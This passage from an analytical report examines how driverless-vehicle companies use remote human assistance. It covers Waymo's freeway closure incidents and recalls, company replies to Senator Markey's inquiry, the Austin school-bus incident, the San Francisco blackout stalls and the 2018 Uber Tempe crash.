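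California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited that incident and the entry of three vehicles into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter dates the Burlingame entry to 5 November, the day before the software update, while Rivers reports that three vehicles entered closed lanes on 9 November. These may be two events or one with a disputed date. If Rivers's date is right, three vehicles entered a closure after Waymo had updated its software to make such entries less likely.

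The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets, which also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Two days later it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed lanes, and at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep the vehicles off freeways.

The second concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle was following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is again a question of defaults, since an officer's order to stop ought to stand until the officer lifts it, even if the vehicle can no longer see the officer. Waymo completed that update on 6 November.

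After the June recall, safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He lists three problems (flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones) for which Waymo applied a quick fix, kept driving and had further incidents, and he asks why anyone should expect the next fix to work. The autumn incidents strengthen his doubt. His suggestion that recalls came only after news coverage is weaker, and he notes that correlation is not causation.

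### Whether the vehicles asked anyone

Neither version of the June recall report says whether a vehicle contacted remote staff about these entries, so the report does not show whether staff approved them or failed to answer. Police1 mentions that Waymo has a remote assistance team, but not whether the vehicle on Interstate 280 used it. Official documents can record such exchanges. In a school-bus case, NTSB quotes both the vehicle's question and the agent's wrong answer.

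The causes Waymo gave are consistent with the vehicles never having requested help. Software that fails to recognise a construction zone would have no basis for requesting help with it. Software that recognised the zone but ranked another hazard higher may have assigned high confidence to a bad choice. In both cases, the software's estimate of p_s in the expected-cost rule would have been far too low. This is an inference from the stated causes, and the vehicles' communication logs could disprove it.

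The June remedy includes changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a vehicle is inside a freeway construction zone, according to the amended report to NHTSA. A person can then help get the vehicle out, but only after it has entered, which is the dangerous part for anyone working behind the cones.

### A low average and a repeated failure

Both records can be accurate because they count different things. Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so they do not raise its crash rate. The incidents were also rare relative to the number of trips. The company provides over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That is about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, or one closed-lane incident for every 260,000 trips.

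But very few of those trips came near a closed freeway lane. If 2,000 of them did, a number invented for illustration, the vehicles would have erred about once in every 180 encounters. The rate per encounter is the relevant one for a road worker behind the cones.

The low average is a good reason not to have a person approve ordinary manoeuvres. The existing arrangement already works well on city streets, and requiring approval would add queues and, judging by the experiments on joint performance, might cause new mistakes. The repeated failure is a reason for a person to make the decision about one class of situation, but it is still hard to say when they should make it.

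At 70 mph, a remote assistant usually can't make a decision on the spot. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that communication delays become a serious problem at that speed. If an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer, the car will have gone another 940 metres.

Staff have hours to decide how to handle a planned closure like those in Phoenix. They can get the road agency's schedule each evening and block the affected ramps, so that no vehicle has to recognise the signs. Koopman's warning applies here, because the schedule will sometimes be wrong and cones will appear unannounced. For those cases, the company could use a cruder trigger than the software's confidence. It could require the vehicle to slow down whenever there is a line of cones beside the lane, and not to cross that line until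 a person has answered.

Police start a traffic break without notice, and the vehicle has to respond on its own by staying behind the slowing traffic. If it repeatedly fails to do so, the only decision left for people is whether to allow it on that kind of road, which the DMV decided with its order.

Under the order, trips that would have used freeways now take longer on streets with junctions and pedestrians, where human drivers crash more often per mile than on freeways. Moving these trips to streets is easier to defend in Waymo's case, because its evidence of safety comes almost entirely from city streets.

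To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and more ordinary miles would not be enough. To be 95% confident that its vehicles enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, the company would need about 3,000 encounters with closures and no entries. Waymo could build up that record safely in its ongoing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, as long as it counts every entry a specialist had to prevent as a failure.

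## Company disclosures about remote assistance

Crash records for driverless fleets reflect any help from remote staff, but the companies do not publish how much help their staff give. Most of what outsiders know about remote assistance comes from the companies' own descriptions. The most detailed are the letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, such as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the driverless-truck company Aurora. The letters explain the procedure well but contain very few results.

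### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a driverless taxi approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The vehicle might send a remote agent a request to identify which lane the cones close.

The vehicle's software decides when to request remote help, and the conditions differ by company. Waymo's vehicles request help when a situation is ambiguous, even if the system could confidently proceed without it. May Mobility's vehicles request help with choices that may take them outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's vehicles may do so because something is blocking a sensor or because the only way forward would break a traffic rule, according to the company's *Smart Choices*. At Tesla, a passenger can also call for help. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet, but the company writes that they are not "in the loop"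 until a vehicle requests help. A vehicle that confidently misreads a closed lane may therefore never contact anyone.

Waymo's vehicle keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo says in its letter that the vehicle resolves "a vast majority" of requests before the agent answers, but gives no figure. Motional's vehicle normally stops before asking. Asking early saves time if the vehicle needs an answer, because an agent is already looking at the scene, but it also sends agents many questions whose answers go unused.

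Waymo's agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds. The video matters most when the software is wrong, because a cone the software missed will also be missing from its picture. Zoox's tool shows what the vehicle intends to do next, and Motional's vehicle sends a proposed plan with its request. The airline pilots who saw a computer's suggestion first were more likely to choose a poor one, so these designs probably get faster answers but make the agent's judgment less independent.

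A remote agent may state a fact or mark a lane as closed. At Waymo, an agent may also ask the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one Waymo example, the vehicle gets guidance to use a private driveway, which it normally avoids, so that a truck can get through a narrow street. A Zoox technician can draw a new route around roadworks with a computer mouse, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*.

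The vehicle then checks the answer against its sensor data. Waymo describes a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. This check works better for obstacles, which the vehicle can detect itself, than for whatever it needed help with. If the software can't tell which lane the cones close, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

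If it gets no answer, an Aurora truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo vehicle that loses its connection should drive on until it finds a suitable place to stop. A Motional vehicle stays where it has stopped, and the company may send someone to it. These plans mostly concern lost connections, but staff can also be too busy to answer a vehicle that is still connected, as in the San Francisco blackout. Zoox gives the clearest plan for that problem. It monitors how busy its staff are and can bring in more of them, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of vehicles in service.

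Sometimes a person has to drive the vehicle manually. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a Waymo after about 30 seconds. He then needed nearly another minute, with the company's help, to switch off the automated system and drive the vehicle into a parking garage.

### Advising, approving and driving

Six of the seven companies say their staff do not drive the vehicles, but the staff they describe have quite different kinds of authority. By Baum and Laux's test, a May Mobility agent who approves a manoeuvre outside the pre-approved behaviour is in the loop, because the vehicle would not perform it without that approval. A Waymo agent is in the loop when a vehicle is stuck until someone answers its question. But if the vehicle resolves the question before the agent answers, the agent has no effect on the outcome.

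Tesla's staff can do more than advise the vehicle. According to Tesla's letter, they can also change its path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. They can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits it to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says it allows this so that staff can move a badly positioned vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it. This is useful where staying still is dangerous, such as on a level crossing. The low speed reduces the risk of remote driving but does not remove it, since a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, the delay that made remote driving worse in the simulator experiment.

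Waymo has built a tool for moving a vehicle that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent could prompt the vehicle to move a short distance forward onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. The company said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. It also says it has never used remote driving. Using this tool would come close, because a person would directly decide when the vehicle moves.

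No one can remotely steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's trucks. The company compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, for example about an unusual road closure. The specialists need only an ordinary US driving licence, although some are former vehicle operators with truck licences. Their advice may matter less for safety than for keeping freight moving, provided the truck can always find a space long enough to pull into when no specialist answers.

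All seven companies develop road vehicles, so their letters are not evidence of how remote staff supervise yard tractors, port vehicles or delivery drones. Speeds, bystanders and safe stopping places are different in those settings.

### What the companies withheld from the Senate inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent each company 14 questions on subjects from drug testing to what happens when the connection fails (Markey, 2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's agents work overseas. On 31 March, Markey published the replies with a report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which also draws on the companies' follow-up answers.

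| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Reported one-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
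| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 ms for US centres and 250 ms for those abroad |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 ms |

No company would say how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo, May Mobility and Tesla cited commercial confidentiality, and Nuro added security and privacy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

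Motional came closest to disclosing how often its vehicles use remote assistance. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These percentages show that the mix of requests has changed, but not how many requests there are. A fleet that made 1,000 requests in 2022 could now make 106 or still make 1,000, and obstacles could account for 6% in either case.

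Waymo argued that the raw number of remote assistance requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its system, but also that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. These two reasons for withholding the number are hard to reconcile. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that companies keep the figures private because they would show how far away truly autonomous vehicles are.

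Older figures don't describe fleets in 2026. In 2023 Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors later closed, said that its vehicles started a remote-assistance session every four to five miles. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo operator recalled intervening about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two Waymo figures may refer to different kinds of events.

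Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill with standards for network delay, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Seventy agents for three thousand vehicles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that this ratio shows the system handles the vast majority of driving situations by itself. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines.

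Seventy people cannot drive 3,000 vehicles at once, so the ratio rules out remote driving of the whole fleet. It does not show how many decisions those people influence, which depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes.

A rough calculation shows how wide the range is. Waymo's vehicles were together driving about 4 million miles a week, or an average of about 24,000 miles every hour. Suppose agents can spend up to 70% of their time on requests, the level above which the missile operators' performance seemed to decline.

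| Average time per request | Most requests 70 agents could handle in an hour | Miles driven per request at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17,640 | 1.3 |
| 30 seconds | 5,880 | 4 |
| 3 minutes | 980 | 24 |

Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, so the number of agents puts only a loose limit on how often they help. If requests take 10 seconds, 70 agents could be helping each vehicle every mile or two, or they could be idle most of the time and helping once every few hundred miles. This calculation covers an average hour, not one in which vehicles need help unusually often. The ratio of agents to vehicles may also be out of date, because it dates from February 2026, when Waymo provided about 400,000 trips a week. The company has since passed 500,000.

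China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule. Compliance with a fixed ratio is easy to check, but the ratio can require too many operators on a quiet night and too few during a flood.

Markey's office is more concerned about who the agents are. Waymo's overseas agents hold Philippine driving licences and are trained in local US road rules. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional makes an exception for a few employees whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because road rules differ. This concern is reasonable for things like the signals on an American school bus, but a company could test agents on those signals directly, and the results would be better evidence of what they know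 than the country that issued their licence.

Working hours may matter as much as licences. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and finish by 6 p.m. The radiologists described earlier became less accurate over a single morning, so a company would need to measure errors in each hour of a shift to know whether its schedule is safe.

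### When network delay matters

Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a vehicle in a dangerous situation needs guidance. Waymo replies that its vehicles avoid collisions without remote help. How much a delay matters depends mainly on whether the vehicle is moving and whether the remote person is steering it.

If the taxi has stopped at the cones and the agent needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, using an agent in the Philippines adds about 200 milliseconds for the round trip, or 2% of that time. If the taxi is still travelling at 65 mph, a delay of 250 milliseconds makes the agent's view 7 metres out of date, while the taxi covers 290 metres in the 10 seconds the agent spends thinking. If it first detected the closed lane 150 metres ahead, it would pass the cones before the answer arrived. The taxi would have to request help much earlier or slow down, even if all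 agents were in the United States.

Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than remote assistance because delay affects every steering correction. The 300-millisecond finding that Senator Markey cites comes from an experiment on remote driving, and his office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Tesla, whose staff may drive vehicles remotely, gave Markey no delay figure. Yet Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the company told California regulators its domestic staff have superior network connectivity.

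The senator asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person starts dealing with it, and from the person's intervention until the vehicle acts. The companies that gave figures mostly reported network delay instead, which is less useful. Waymo described its average total response time only as "a matter of seconds". An average can be short even when some waits are very long. If 99% of requests take 5 seconds and the other 1% take 10 minutes, the average is about 11 seconds.

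### Whether advisers share responsibility for safety

The companies argue that the vehicle can drive safely without help and reject unsafe advice, so a human adviser only adds protection. Tesla has told California regulators that remote support is a safeguard used throughout the industry. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) argues that people should talk about the partnership between humans and automated vehicles as normal. There is a good case for this view, since a vehicle that asks before crossing a solid line is probably safer than one that proceeds when unsure.

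Markey objects that it can be hard in practice to distinguish operating a vehicle from giving its system specific directives. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman calls the companies' account a way to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early. Waymo has said that its car is always responsible for its own driving. Koopman answers in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car cannot be legally responsible for anything because it is not a legal person.

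In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) expects human involvement to last beyond this decade and wants companies to reduce it without making the vehicles less safe. The title uses "driver" more loosely than SAE International does, but this does not affect his point about safety. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) argues that remote assistants have many roles and that all of them affect safety. An assistant who gives a wrong answer can contribute to a crash without touching any controls.

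Zoox's statements support him on this point. In a letter about an exemption for the company's vehicles, NHTSA noted Zoox's statement that remote assistants would monitor the operation "to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company also included the people and processes that support its fleet when it assessed the robotaxi's safety. A company that relies on its staff to show that its fleet is safe should also include their mistakes in the assessment.

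The vehicle's ability to reject advice is a safeguard, but its value depends on which mistakes it catches. It could stop nearly every vehicle from driving into a cyclist and still miss most wrong advice about signs and signals. The Austin case shows that wrong advice can get through, although one case can't show how often.

### Figures that would allow an outside check

The companies already collect much of the evidence an outsider would need. Aurora records each assistance session, and May Mobility records its agents' screens. Waymo logs every interaction and measures its agents' correctness and handling time. But none of the letters includes an error rate.

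The companies also disclosed little about incidents involving remote assistance. Motional reported that remote help had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, while Aurora replied only that its specialists do not operate the trucks. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with the government, which would not include a remote assistant's wrong answer if it caused no crash.

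Waymo has gone further than the other companies by hiring the certification organisation TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres and confirmed that its practices followed an industry guideline. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's own statements, but checking training and procedures does not reveal how often agents make mistakes. *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026) reports Koopman's complaint that Waymo's claims lack continuing independent oversight.

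The number of requests would not be enough by itself. Suppose two companies each drive 4 million miles a week. The first company's vehicles ask for help every 10 miles, its agents answer 1 request in 1,000 wrongly, and the vehicles reject half of the wrong answers. They act on 200 wrong answers a week. The second company's vehicles ask only every 100 miles, but its agents answer 1 in 100 wrongly and the vehicles reject none of the wrong answers. They act on 400. Waymo is right that a raw count could mislead, but the remedy is to publish the other figures with it:

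- requests per 1,000 miles, separating those that the vehicle resolved, those that an agent answered and those that changed the vehicle's plan
- the time from request to answer, including the slowest 1%, for each hour of the day
- unanswered requests, with where each vehicle stopped and for how long
- wrong answers in a random sample of requests, and the share that the vehicle rejected
- situations in which the vehicle should have asked for help and did not

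Cases in which a vehicle needed help but didn't request it are the hardest to measure, because there is no request to count. To find them, investigators would have to search driving records for events such as entries into closed lanes, then check whether the vehicle had contacted anyone. Remote-assistance records also leave out staff who work outside remote assistance. For example, Futurism cites an Electrek report that Tesla appeared to have people following its Austin robotaxis in other cars.

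*San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a proposed federal law, the AV Safety Data Act, would make data on unexpected stops public. The data would help outsiders find vehicles that stopped without getting an answer from remote assistants, but not vehicles that acted on a wrong answer.

Waymo objected to putting sensitive data in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and Aurora and Tesla offered to discuss some matters privately. NHTSA could still collect the figures from all seven companies, keep the detailed records confidential and publish a few rates for each. Setting common definitions first would also address May Mobility's objection that the companies' numbers are not comparable.

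## Incident investigations: wrong actions and missing actions

Investigators can often get records that companies keep from the public, such as the exact question a vehicle sent to a remote agent and the agent's answer. Reports on five events are detailed enough to follow closely the step where a person or system acted or failed to act. A Waymo in Austin and a Cruise taxi in San Francisco moved when they should have stayed still. An Uber test vehicle in Tempe braked too late, and Waymos blocked San Francisco junctions during a blackout while they waited for people to answer. The oldest event, a mid-air collision over southern Germany, happened after two crews obeyed different authorities.

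### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

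The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The vehicle had already stopped, and the right outcome was no further action until the bus folded in its stop arms. The decision seems to have been the agent's, because the vehicle moved only after the agent answered. This isn't certain, since Waymo's vehicles keep making their own decisions while they wait for a reply, and the NTSB has not published what this one would have done without one.

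The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026 and has not yet determined the probable cause. Nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question, or been influenced by the cars that kept driving past. This agent worked in the United States, so overseas staffing, which worries Senator Markey, was not a factor.

### The yes-or-no question

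The prompt's wording may have made a wrong answer more likely. It combines two questions: whether the object is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the bus was a city bus, that its lights were off, or that the agent could not see any lights.

An agent who notices nothing can also answer "No", whether or not that is correct. Suppose the vehicle had instead asked, "Has the bus turned off its red lights and folded in its stop arms?" An agent who noticed nothing would probably still answer "No", but the vehicle would then stay where it was, so the lapse of attention would cause a delay instead of a violation. To release the vehicle, the agent would have to see that the lights were off and the stop arms were folded in.

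With this wording, a vehicle that stops for a parked, empty school bus would need a positive answer before it could leave, and a hesitant agent might hold it there for some time. On a two-way street in the morning rush, the delay would annoy the drivers behind, but the expected-cost rule clearly favours waiting when children may be crossing.

### Whether the vehicle could have rejected the answer

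Five weeks after the Austin event, Waymo wrote in a letter that its vehicles can reject an agent's advice (published by Senator Edward Markey's office, 2026). The company also wrote that it checks every software release to confirm that the vehicles refuse unsafe paths.

This safeguard was of little use in Austin because the agent had supplied information about the bus rather than a path. The vehicle could have rejected the answer only by giving its own reading of the signals priority over the agent's.

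It may have had good reason to do so. Suppose, as an invented example, that the vehicle is 90% sure the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After the agent says "No", there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are active. If the vehicle had been only 50% sure, the chance would be 2%. A vehicle that was nearly sure before asking should therefore not drive off after one "No". It could ask a second agent or wait for the lights to go out.

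A Waymo vehicle's ability to avoid a child while it passes a bus provides real but limited protection. Waymo cited this ability when discussing an earlier series of violations, noting that its sensors remained fully functional, and it could make the same argument here. But by the company's own account, its vehicle in Santa Monica hit the girl even though it detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

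### The December 2025 recall and a different cause

Waymo vehicles had been passing Austin's school buses for months, and the company had already recalled its software once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The vehicles were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With this software, a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

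In these cases the system acted without requesting human input. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It updated its vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The stated repair stopped the software from ranking a clear road above a stopped school bus. The January violation looked the same from the street but needed a different repair, because this one would not have corrected an agent who gave a wrong answer.

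There may have been other causes. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (Koopman) argues that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos, because many of the vehicles did not visibly stop or slow down. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin by late January, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August software, so any Atlanta violation before then must have had another cause.

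The violations continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had made changes. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists less drastic options, such as safety drivers in the cars or bus-tracking apps to keep vehicles away from the buses. With any of these measures, people would have decided in advance for the whole fleet, and no agent would have had to judge a bus from a camera image in a few seconds.

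### The recall query and eight months without a citation

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

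This reply deserves some weight. The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks. At that rate, there would have been about 34 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and the opening of the query. Even at a third of that rate, zero citations would be very unlikely by chance, so something probably improved.

But a citation depends on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's cases were discovered mainly because the district's buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone has to witness the violation. Waymo's own monitoring found the first event in the recall, on 22 September 2025, and that event led to no citation. The absence of citations also does not explain any improvement. The vehicles may recognise signals better, the agents may answer better, or the vehicles may ask less often.

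Five human drivers also passed the same bus on 12 January. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says the company's record around school buses is better than that of human drivers, and cites their more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate was perhaps 10 times worse than theirs. Settling this would require dividing each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met in Austin, but Waymo has given only a national figure of "thousands" of encounters a week.

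Every vehicle in a fleet can also repeat an error until the company changes the software or the instructions to its agents, whereas a fine gives one human driver a reason to change. Koopman cites Austin's experience that only 2% of the human drivers its cameras catch repeat the violation.

### Waiting for answers in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a vehicle also sends an agent a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer, which usually comes soon.

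For the first five hours, the vehicles had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, so some vehicles stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its vehicles or call them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo says this total includes some ordinary stops in traffic, so it isn't a count of unanswered requests. More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

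The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a vehicle by hand. This agrees with Waymo's percentage, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not vehicles.

SFCTA reports that at least three of these vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) quotes a Waymo representative describing a "small number of instances" in which the company's vehicles obstructed first responders. The two accounts are compatible, but the average length of a stop would not show harm like the ambulance delay.

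City staff could not easily correct the vehicles either. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. That evening, both the vehicles and the city were waiting for Waymo to respond. A person outside a vehicle who wants it moved needs a way to reach someone with the authority to move it.

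### Explanations for the backlog

Soon after the blackout, Smith offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the vehicles lost their wireless connection, they rejected the agents' recommendations, or Waymo managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's filing fits the third best. It describes a surge in requests and slow replies, and the vehicles usually drove on eventually, which would be unlikely if they had rejected every recommendation.

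Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the first car in a line is waiting for an agent, answering the third car first achieves nothing. A queue that treats each vehicle separately can therefore waste the time of the few agents available, making delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman calls the event an "operational management failure", since the cars' software did not appear to have failed. This seems to describe the evening accurately. Each vehicle followed a cautious rule, and the harm came from applying that rule in hundreds of places at once, with too few people to respond.

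The individual cars should usually have crossed the junction on their own, as they had done all afternoon. A car that was truly unsure could reasonably take no action, but only where it blocked nobody. Waymo's managers could have stopped new trips across the fleet before 5:55 p.m. The company told the city that it did not stop service at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It had also relied on the electricity company's overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return.

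The event also gives some reason to doubt the vehicles' Level 4 label. Smith argues that a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for assistance where a human driver would not.

### Letting the vehicles decide more for themselves

After the blackout, Waymo changed its staff procedures and its vehicles' defaults. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and that new software would let vehicles cross dark junctions "more decisively". According to the later filing, Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives each vehicle more context and reduces its need to request confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts staff.

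The change replaces many separate approvals with one decision about a region. This is a sensible response to a surge, because the vehicles' requests were all much the same, but it also means that one mistake affects more vehicles. If someone marks a region too broadly, vehicles may be more likely to treat a signal as dark from a power cut when it only appears unlit because the camera's view is blocked. A region where the lights have failed will also still have junctions where a police officer is directing traffic, a situation that led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026.

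Waymo's best evidence for the change is that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but an agent had confirmed an unknown number of those crossings. If all the crossings were safe and the vehicles had made them alone, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 goes seriously wrong. The crossings that needed confirmation were probably the harder ones, and vehicles will now make such crossings unaided more often.

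### Tempe: one second without braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Unlike the blackout vehicles, which waited for people who were too busy, it relied on a single operator behind the wheel, who was looking elsewhere. The NTSB's 2019 final report describes the seconds before the crash.

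| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The sensors detected Herzberg, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and held back its braking |
| 0.2 seconds before | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| Impact | The car hit her at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

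In the first few seconds, the software switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path, so it did not recognize in time that she was crossing the road.

Uber built in the one-second pause to prevent violent braking for hazards that weren't there. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator could take over. False alarms are a real problem, but Uber's car did not sound its alarm until the second was over, so the decision was left to an operator who had received no signal that one was needed.

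By a rough calculation, braking immediately instead of pausing would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 43 mph and was about 23 metres from the point of impact. It needed 26 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s². This calculation ignores the time that brakes take to build up force.

The software's next rule made things worse. After the pause, the software would brake at its limit only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the car sounded the alarm and slowed gradually. An expected-cost rule would never treat these cases so differently, because a pedestrian is far more likely to survive an impact at 15 mph than at 39 mph.

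The system should have acted on its own. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and kept Volvo's braking on.

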